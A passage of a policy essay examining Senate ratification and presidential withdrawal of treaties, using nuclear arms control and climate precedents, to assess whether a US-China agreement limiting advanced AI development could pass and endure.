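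The closest recent precedent for limiting a commercial technology is more encouraging. In 2022 the Senate voted 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favor, for the Kigali Amendment, which phases down certain refrigerant gases. American manufacturers wanted the treaty because they already made substitutes. Congress had also passed the domestic law two years earlier. It could likewise pass a law limiting AI before the Senate votes on a treaty, but AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

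### How the Senate came to reject the test ban

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996, and Clinton signed it two weeks later. The treaty has no end date and forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It can enter into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes have ratified it, including the United States, Russia and China.

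Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Helms refused to hold hearings on it until the Senate had considered two other agreements that he hoped to defeat, on missile defence and climate change. Democrats complained about the delay for two years, and in July 1999 all 45 of them signed a letter asking for hearings. Meanwhile Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, was quietly gathering votes against the treaty. By September he and his allies had more than the 34 needed to block it.

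At the end of that month Lott unexpectedly offered a quick vote. Democrats had demanded action for so long that they could hardly refuse, and they accepted after securing a few more days. The Armed Services Committee held three days of hearings and the Foreign Relations Committee held one. The Senate began debate on 8 October, about a week after setting the timetable, whereas it had taken months over earlier arms treaties.

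The White House soon realised that it would lose. On 11 October Clinton asked the Senate to postpone the vote, and 62 senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter supporting a delay. But the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent, so a single senator could block any change. Republican leaders wanted a firm promise that the treaty would not return while Clinton was in office. Democrats would not rule out bringing it back in an emergency, and several conservatives insisted on voting anyway.

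The Senate voted on 13 October. Forty-eight senators supported the treaty and 51 opposed it, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Four Republicans voted yes. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, voted "present" to protest the rushed procedure. The result was unusual, because presidents tend to hold back treaties they expect to lose. Bradley says the Senate rarely defeats a treaty outright and cites the test ban and the Treaty of Versailles as two prominent cases in which it did.

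### The case against the treaty

The debate over verification was about very small explosions. The treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations that detect shock waves and sample the air for radioactive material. A party may also request an inspection on another's territory, which needs approval from 30 of the executive council's 51 members. Opponents argued that a cheater could hide a low-yield test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. The empty space absorbs part of the shock, so the surrounding rock transmits a weaker signal.

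Supporters accepted that the network might miss some tests, but replied that these would be too small to help a country develop advanced new weapons. They added that the United States would watch for foreign tests with or without a treaty, but only a treaty could give it a right to request inspections. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about what counts as adequate verification. Opponents wanted to detect any violation, while supporters thought it was enough to detect violations that would change the military balance.

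This argument has continued. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the experiment would improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear test and links it to allegations that China is secretly testing in this way.

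The other main objection was that American warheads might deteriorate. The government was replacing explosive tests with a programme of laboratory experiments, inspections and computer simulation. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators the programme was making progress, but they could not guarantee it would always be enough. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty, while six former defence secretaries opposed it.

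The treaty's permanence made these doubts more serious. A senator who thought the simulations would probably work for ten years might still hesitate to rely on them forever. American negotiators had proposed an easier exit after ten years, but Clinton dropped the idea in 1995 because other countries objected. To reassure the Senate, he later promised he would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify an essential type of warhead without testing.

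An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. Senators would want to know that the United States could leave if the limit became dangerous, but China would want leaving to be difficult. A detailed list of reasons for withdrawal might win votes in the Senate and make the promise less valuable to China.

### Why the treaty failed

Growing hostility to Clinton probably does not fully explain why Republican support fell from 29 votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 to four for the test-ban treaty. The Senate rejected the test ban eight months after acquitting Clinton in an impeachment trial, when many Republicans had no wish to give him a success, and the nearly party-line result is consistent with that motive. But the president, the committee chair and the size of the Republican majority had all been the same in 1997.

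Others blamed the White House. It had no senior official in charge of winning the vote until very late, and it let Senate Democrats demand a vote before anyone had counted the treaty's supporters. In 1997 it had spent months courting individual Republicans. Better management would probably have prevented the defeat of October 1999, because the administration could have refused Lott's timetable, but whether it would have produced 67 votes is less clear. Even with all 45 Democrats, the treaty needed 22 Republicans. Twenty-four had signed the letter asking for a delay, but a senator could sign to spare the country an embarrassing defeat without supporting the treaty.

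Richard Lugar's opposition is the best evidence that the treaty's substance mattered. Lugar, of Indiana, was among the Senate's leading Republican supporters of arms control and had worked to pass the Chemical Weapons Convention. He criticised the hurried debate, but he opposed the test ban on its merits, because he was not convinced that the government could verify it or maintain its warheads without testing. Without Lugar's support, the treaty had little chance of winning the votes of 22 other Republicans. Partisanship and poor management made the defeat larger and more public, but the treaty would probably have failed anyway.

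Showing that an AI limit can be verified is therefore more urgent than counting votes for it. In 1999 the laboratories were still building the tools that were supposed to replace nuclear testing, so senators had to trust that these would work. If a president submitted an AI treaty before inspectors had shown that they could detect a hidden training run, opponents could again object that the treaty depended on unproven tools.

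### A limit kept without ratification

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress then passed a law that halted testing for nine months, allowed only a limited number of tests until September 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked these restrictions but signed the bill, which also funded other programmes. Clinton extended the pause in 1993, so the United States had already stopped testing when he signed the test-ban treaty.

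The legal ban probably ended in May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Since then, each president has chosen whether to continue the moratorium. George W. Bush's administration openly opposed the treaty. Bradley quotes a 2005 written answer in which Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Senate that the United States would "not become a party to it". The administration still continued the moratorium. It also avoided sending a formal notice like the one it had sent about the International Criminal Court, and did not answer a 2003 letter in which Kyl asked about the treaty's status.

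The moratorium has survived nine presidential elections, six of which transferred the White House to the other party. If each term had carried a 25 per cent risk of reversal, the moratorium would have had about a 7.5 per cent chance of lasting this long. One case cannot establish a general rate, especially a case chosen because it lasted, but it does show that an American limit can last a long time without ratification.

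The most likely explanation is that the United States had little to gain from more testing. It had conducted more than 1,000 tests and had the most advanced laboratories, so a general halt preserved its advantage. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' view that if the country resumed full tests, others would follow and use the chance to catch up. In the repeated game, the temptation payoff T was low. The laboratories also found ways to maintain warheads without explosions, which weakened one of the strongest arguments for leaving.

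A cap on AI could likewise preserve an American lead at first. But developing more capable models would remain far more valuable than nuclear testing, because it brings commercial income as well as military power. Companies and investors would join weapons designers in telling a president that it was time to resume.

### Testing since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Defense Department. It regularly conducts tests without a nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and statements by the vice president and the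 defence secretary did not clarify which he meant. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

As far as is publicly known, the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since the announcement. The Nevada explosion of September 2026 used only chemical explosives and was meant to help detect other countries' tests. In October 2026 the administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). So the president's statements have cast doubt on the moratorium, but the government appears to have kept it. A foreign government that has to plan several years ahead must still take those statements into account.

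Russia and China signed the treaty on the same day as the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying this restored parity with the United States. It remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. After Trump's announcement, President Putin told officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations. China has never ratified the treaty. Its last announced test was in July 1996, and it denies American allegations that it has tested secretly since then.

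The Senate vote therefore did not lead either country to resume open testing. But it left all three not fully bound by the treaty, and without the inspections that might have resolved the allegations against China. Such incomplete verification would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because companies can conceal computations more easily than governments can conceal large explosions.

### SALT II, another limit the Senate never approved

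In June 1979 President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which capped long-range missiles and bombers. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November by only nine votes to six. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

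Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as a bad deal. Bradley recounts that in 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the committee that the administration considered the treaty "dead" and had informed the Soviets. But that same year Reagan announced that the United States would not undercut existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985, when a new missile submarine began its trials, the navy took an older one out of service to stay within the limits.

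Reagan's policy lasted until 1986. That May, he cited Soviet violations and said that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT II. In November, the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired at the end of 1985. The two countries had therefore broadly followed its main numerical limits for longer than it was meant to last.

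SALT II shows that a new president does not always discard a predecessor's promise. Reagan rejected the treaty but kept its limits for more than five years, because Soviet forces might otherwise have grown faster than American ones. The limits were not guaranteed to last, however, because Reagan could end the policy with an announcement, without the Senate's consent or the notice period in the treaty's withdrawal clause.

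Satellites made this informal restraint easier, because each side could count most of the other's launchers from space. Carter and Brezhnev had also agreed on detailed definitions of what to count, which remained useful without ratification. An unratified AI agreement could work similarly only if both sides agreed on how to measure computing power and had some way to observe it.

### What a vote on an AI limit would face

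In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump before his meeting with President Xi. They asked for a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI models. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The senators compared the task to US-Soviet nuclear negotiations, which produced agreements despite deep hostility. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

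The 17 senators who signed the letter asked Trump only to consider a pause, so they can't be counted as votes for one. They made up little more than a third of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus. Others had different priorities, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, who was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and the equipment to make them. A senator can support both a pause and these restrictions, but China might be less willing to accept a limit while Washington was trying to slow its progress by other means.

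Some members of the Democratic caucus have gone further. In September Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a law to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On 6 December Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also wants a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). These proposals for American law could help to carry out an international limit, but neither would by itself bind China.

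Republican leaders have been more hostile to limits. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". He also rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations, according to the Greek news site ENIKOS's (2026) summary of a Politico article.

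Some Republican senators want more oversight. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Todd Young of Indiana urged the White House to do more because AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and power grids, according to Gold (2026) in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. John Thune, then the majority leader, was working on a narrower bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax but wanted industry to lead.

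None of these positions supports a mutual limit with China. Even domestic rules have proved difficult. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a safety bill had stalled by the end of September. Neither Hawley nor Young has said he would vote for a treaty, and even with both their votes it would need nine more Republicans.

Narrower agreements attract more support. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, asked Trump to coordinate more closely with China on testing AI systems and reporting incidents. Two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, asked for a Chinese commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). A treaty on such subjects might reach 67 votes sooner, but it would require much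 less of either country than a limit on AI development would.

The number of Republican votes for a treaty could depend on the president's position. In the next Congress, a Republican president will face a Democratic Senate majority, as in 1972 and 1988, when the Senate approved arms treaties with more than 90 per cent of the vote. Both times, the president could bring his own party along, and most of the opposition already favoured a deal. If Trump changed his mind and negotiated an AI limit, 11 Republicans might plausibly vote for it. A Democratic president elected in 2028 might find Republican votes much harder to win, as Clinton did in 1999.

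In exchange for those votes, Republicans might ask for more money for military AI, tighter chip controls or a broad right to withdraw. Granting any of these would make the treaty easier to pass but could make it less attractive to China. Delay is also a problem. If an AI treaty took as long to reach a vote as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the wait would outlast at least one presidential term, and the treaty's technical limits might be obsolete before they took effect.

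## How a president takes the United States out of a treaty

Presidents need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to bring the United States into a treaty, but modern presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. The Constitution determines who in the US government may decide to leave, but whether the country still has obligations to the other parties afterward depends on international law.

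### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

A withdrawal clause usually sets a notice period, which gives the other parties time to bargain or prepare. Some clauses add further conditions.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | One year | No exit in the first 20 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | "Supreme interests"; notice also goes to the UN Security Council |
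| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972, and INF, 1987 | Six months | "Supreme interests" |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Six months | The remaining parties hold a conference |
| UN climate convention, 1992, and Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | No notice in the first three years |

Arms control treaties commonly include a "supreme interests" clause. It lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it requires the party to describe those events in its notice. The departing government itself judges whether the events are serious enough. The United States left both missile treaties under such a clause. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a president could cite a suspected Chinese breakthrough, because the notice must state reasons but doesn't have to prove them.

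Under the Vienna Convention, a government can take back its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect, so a new president can cancel an exit that is still pending. To complete an exit before leaving office, a president whose term ends in January 2029 would have to give notice by July 2028 if the treaty requires six months' notice, or by January 2028 if it requires a year's.

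### Whether a treaty can forbid exit

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the party must give 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and it remains a party.

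A government might instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Courts apply the test strictly. In 1992 Hungary ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's reduced profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. The argument would probably also fail for a government that left an AI treaty because the technology had advanced quickly, since everyone who signed would have expected fast progress.

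Negotiators can therefore write a treaty that gives no party a right to withdraw. The parties could still all agree to end it, and if one seriously broke it, the other could suspend or end it. But a president who withdrew anyway would break the treaty, and China could do little beyond resuming its own development. Since the 1980s, the International Court of Justice has been able to hear cases against the United States only when the country has consented, for example in a particular treaty. A treaty that banned withdrawal would also get fewer votes in the Senate.

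### Who decides in Washington

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice developed. In 1798, with war looming, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. Through the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually authorised an exit in advance or approved it afterwards. President McKinley departed from this practice in 1899, when he ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without either. Such unilateral action became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and was the norm by the end of the twentieth century.

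Defenders of presidential power compare treaties to appointments, because a president needs the Senate's consent to appoint a cabinet secretary but not to dismiss one. Their opponents compare treaties to statutes, which the Constitution also calls the supreme law of the land and which a president cannot repeal. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes a "mirror image rule" proposed by Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser. Under this rule, which no court has adopted, leaving a treaty would need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, much as joining does.

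The Supreme Court came closest to deciding whether a president can end a treaty without Congress in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Congress had earlier said in a law that the president should consult it first, but it had not forbidden him to end the treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding the question.

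Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought the dispute was a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. Lewis Powell also voted to dismiss, but because Congress had taken no formal action against the exit, so there was not yet a conflict to settle. If Congress had acted, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that ending the treaty followed from the president's power to recognise governments.

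Lower courts have since followed Rehnquist. In 2002, for example, a federal court dismissed House members' challenge to the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), an influential summary of the law by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, concludes that a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it. Under the mainstream reading, this power applies only if neither Congress nor the Senate, in its resolution of consent, has limited withdrawal. A president could therefore withdraw from an ordinary AI treaty without Congress's approval, as long as the notice complied with the treaty's terms.

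### What a later Congress can undo

Congress can also override a treaty without the United States leaving it, because American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. One of the leading cases concerned an 1880 treaty with China, in which the United States agreed that Chinese labourers already living in the country could leave and return freely. In October 1888 Congress barred them from returning, even if they held official re-entry certificates. Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, was sailing back when the law passed. The Supreme Court accepted in 1889 that the law broke the treaty, but upheld the law because it was more recent.

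Congress cannot make its own laws permanent either. If a statute promised to keep an AI limit for 50 years, a later Congress could repeal it. But repeal is difficult, because it needs majorities in both houses, normally 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A statute that restricts withdrawal could therefore make an AI treaty considerably harder to leave, if presidents obeyed it. Congress has tried to restrict treaty withdrawal by statute twice in recent years.

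### The Open Skies notice period

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In December 2019, when the Trump administration was considering leaving, Congress required the secretaries of state and defence to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave the other parties notice of withdrawal. They also had to certify that leaving served national security and that the government had consulted the other parties. Trump signed the law but said he would apply it only as far as his constitutional powers allowed.

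On 22 May 2020 the secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving the treaty, and the government notified the other members the same day. The Justice Department defended this in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The office's opinions normally bind the executive branch, but not Congress or the courts. The office argued that only the president can carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy, and that using a withdrawal clause is part of both. It relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. The Court held that only the president can decide which governments to recognise, and the office reasoned that leaving a treaty likewise requires the country to speak with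 one voice.

If the administration had waited the four months, it could not have given notice until 19 September 2020, and the exit would have taken effect on about 19 March 2021. President Biden took office on 20 January and could have cancelled it before then. Instead, the exit became final on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden won the election.

A court would probably have judged the requirement by the test in Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when a statute forbids the action. In the last case, the president wins only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

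The office's claim of exclusive power is open to doubt. *Zivotofsky* concerned the recognition of foreign governments, and the Court also warned that Congress keeps its ordinary checks on the president in foreign affairs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch had apparently never before claimed in public that Congress could not restrict withdrawal. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, treats withdrawal as a power that the two branches share, which Congress can limit by statute and the Senate can limit through conditions on its consent. However, the 2019 law required consultation with foreign governments, and a court might well see that requirement as an intrusion on diplomacy.

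A lawsuit might never have reached these questions. Some members of Congress criticised the exit, but neither house took formal action. Even a successful lawsuit might have come too late, because treaty partners do not ordinarily check whether a government followed its own law in giving notice. Rademaker makes this point in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021), against the idea that Biden could simply declare the notice void. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin the treaty.

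### The law against leaving NATO

In 2023 Congress went further with Section 1250A of the annual defence law. It forbids the president to suspend, end or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars the use of federal money for an unauthorised exit and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. It appears to be the first statute to forbid a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. One of its sponsors, Marco Rubio, became Trump's Secretary of State in 2025. The 2020 opinion remains in place, so the executive branch may still regard such a law as unconstitutional.

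If a president left NATO in defiance of Section 1250A, the government would first argue that the case was a political question. That argument is weaker than it was in 1979, because Congress has now taken the kind of formal action that Powell found missing then. In 2012, in an earlier round of the Jerusalem passport case, eight justices agreed that the courts could decide whether a president had to obey a statute on foreign affairs. The majority reasoned that courts normally decide whether a law is constitutional.

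Standing would be a greater obstacle. A person who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury of their own, which the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test when the injury is to Congress as a whole. They have a better chance if the president's action completely nullified their votes, and a better chance still if their chamber authorises the lawsuit. An early Senate version of Section 1250A would have created a way to authorise such a lawsuit, but Congress dropped that provision from the final text. A private company might have standing if it lost the advantages that American law gives firms from NATO countries in defence contracts.

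If a court did rule on whether Congress can restrict withdrawal from a treaty by law, it would apply Jackson's test, and the president would have to show that the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone. The Congressional Research Service concludes that both sides would have real arguments, since no precedent settles the question. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) observes that few scholars have considered what happens when a president refuses to obey such a law.

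### What a similar law would be worth to China

A simple calculation suggests how much an exit law could reduce the reversal risk, q. Let w be the chance per term that a new president wants to leave an AI treaty, and c the chance that Congress would agree. Let b be the chance that a president whom Congress refuses leaves anyway and gets away with it. Then:

q = w(c + (1 − c)b)

Suppose w is 25 per cent and c is one-third. Without an exit law, b is effectively 1 and q is 25 per cent. With a law that every president obeys, b is 0 and q falls to about 8 per cent. In the earlier model, China would then keep the deal in three of the six cases instead of two. But if China thought a president had an even chance of defying the law successfully, q would be about 17 per cent, and the law would not change China's decision in any of the six. With these numbers, the law changes China's decision only if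 b is 40 per cent or less. Because the legal position of Section 1250A is untested, China has little reason to assume a figure that low.

Negotiators could strengthen such a law by repeating its condition in the treaty. The withdrawal clause might make an American notice valid only with proof that Congress has approved it. A president who sent a notice without that proof would violate international law as well as the statute, and could not rely on the *Restatement*, which covers only withdrawals that international law permits.

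Congress would have a stronger legal basis for regulating AI companies than for regulating diplomacy. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress has significant powers over foreign commerce and may change a treaty's effect in domestic law. It objected to the Open Skies requirement because that requirement regulated the president's dealings with other countries. A statutory cap on training runs would regulate companies, so the office's reasoning would give a president little basis for ignoring the cap after leaving the treaty.

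Laws governing withdrawal cannot make a president carry out a treaty diligently. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* notes that in 2025, while still a party to the UN climate convention, the United States failed to submit a required report on its greenhouse gas emissions and stayed away from key climate meetings. A president who disliked an AI limit could similarly remain in the treaty but neglect inspections.

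### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets and reports its own targets for cutting emissions. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote, and the country has since left it twice.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The Obama administration signs the agreement |
| 4 November 2016 | The agreement enters into force |
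| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | Trump's administration gives notice on the first day allowed |
| 4 November 2020 | The United States leaves, a day after the presidential election |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden starts the process of rejoining on his first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's second administration gives notice |
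| 27 January 2026 | The United States leaves again |

A UN spokesman quoted by 21st Century Chronicle gave the dates of the first exit and return. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) gives the dates of the second exit.

The three-year waiting period and the year's notice kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, and it was then out for only 107 days before Biden rejoined. When Trump returned to office, more than three years had passed since Biden rejoined, so only the year's notice delayed his second withdrawal, and he gave that notice within a week. If an AI treaty with the same terms entered into force in early 2027, no party could lawfully leave before early 2031, two years into the next presidential term. After that, any president could leave on a year's notice.

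The delay applied to formal membership and did not oblige Trump to pursue Obama's emissions targets. An AI treaty would need to impose stricter duties during the notice period, or a company could begin a forbidden training run on the day the president announced the exit.

### The January 2026 memorandum

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, has stronger domestic backing. The Senate consented to it in 1992 without opposition, and Trump stayed in it throughout his first term. On 7 January 2026, however, he ordered the government to withdraw from the convention along with other organizations and treaties, 66 bodies in all, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. Many are forums, funds or UN offices,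 such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and UN Water.

The memorandum left it unclear whether the United States would formally leave the convention, because it defined withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, which a government can do while remaining a party. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) then recorded a formal American notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, so the United States is still a party and Trump could still cancel the notice. No other country has left the convention.

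Koh had predicted that any attempt to leave would be challenged in court at once, according to Climate Home News' *Legal experts say Trump could quit Paris pact*. But a challenger would have a weaker case than one suing under Section 1250A. Congress has funded some of the convention's work but has never forbidden withdrawal, so the exit falls into the middle category of Jackson's test, where the president's power is uncertain. Nevitt and Patel think the withdrawal will almost certainly stand.

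The convention had what supporters of the treaty form recommend: Senate consent, support from both parties and more than 30 years in force. It also demanded little, since its emissions target for rich countries was not legally binding. A president was still willing to leave it, so even unanimous Senate consent to an AI treaty would not prevent a later president from leaving.

### Whether a later president could rejoin

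Under international law, a president who takes office in January 2029 could quickly rejoin the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement. Membership of the convention begins 90 days after a country deposits the necessary document, and joining the Paris Agreement, which is open only to members of the convention, takes another 30 days. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the Democrats' midterm gains offered a chance to start preparing a return to the agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the president would need a new two-thirds vote of the Senate.

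In *Rejoining Treaties* (2020), Galbraith argues that the 1992 consent would be enough for a president to rejoin. Senate resolutions typically have no expiry date and do not limit the president to joining once. Presidents already rely on old resolutions. President Nixon, for example, ratified the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1972, seven years after the Senate approved it. When George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2003, he apparently relied on the law that had authorised membership decades earlier. Galbraith adds that a president who can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally should not also be able to erase the Senate's approval of it. The Just Security article, which Galbraith co-wrote, takes the same position, and Nevitt and Patel largely follow it.

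Rademaker, writing about Open Skies, replies that the Senate's consent to a treaty can be used only once. Otherwise, a president could revive the defence treaty with Taiwan that Carter ended, and commit the country to fight China on the basis of a 1955 Senate vote. The same clause of the Constitution covers appointments, yet nobody thinks a president can reappoint a former cabinet secretary without a new Senate vote. Supporters of rejoining answer the Taiwan example by arguing that Congress implicitly cancelled the 1955 consent by passing a 1979 law based on unofficial relations with the island. Rademaker objects that the president would decide when Congress had cancelled a consent.

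Galbraith has the better argument based on the wording of the resolutions, but no president has yet rejoined an Article II treaty this way. The courts may never settle the matter. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told E&E News that courts might find that the question is political or that the challengers lack standing, as they have in cases about leaving treaties. If they did, a president who wanted to rejoin would probably succeed.

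The power to rejoin would be less useful for an AI treaty with China. The climate convention continues without the United States, so there is still a treaty to rejoin, but a two-party treaty ends when either country leaves. As Galbraith notes, a president cannot restore it without the other country's agreement. By the time a president tried, China might have been developing AI again for several years, and it would have to decide whether to give up its new systems in return for a promise the United States had already withdrawn once.

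## The withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile and Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaties

The United States has left two permanent treaties with Moscow that limited missiles or defences against them. In 2001 it gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, without accusing Russia of a violation. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation that two administrations had documented. China's leaders could take these exits as a warning that no American limit on AI would last, or they could conclude that the United States keeps such treaties for a long time and leaves mainly when the other side cheats.

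### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel freer to strike first, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. To prevent this, the ABM Treaty allowed each side only two defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned any defence of a whole country, as well as interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

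Each side used its own satellites and sensors to monitor the other. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, notes that the parties promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide from it. A joint commission handled questions about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but the parties agreed to review it every five years.

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting a wider missile defence than the ABM Treaty allowed. On 13 December, three months after the September 11 attacks, he announced that the United States would leave the treaty in six months. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his speech and the formal notice. Bush argued that the hostile Soviet Union was gone and that the main danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states" seeking long-range missiles. The notice cited these threats as the "extraordinary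 events" that the withdrawal clause required.

Joe Biden, then a senior Democratic senator, doubted that such threats jeopardised the country's supreme interests. But he admitted that this was only a "nice legal argument" and would not stop the president, according to Boese in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. He and Carl Levin, another Democrat, pointed out that the military chiefs considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country.

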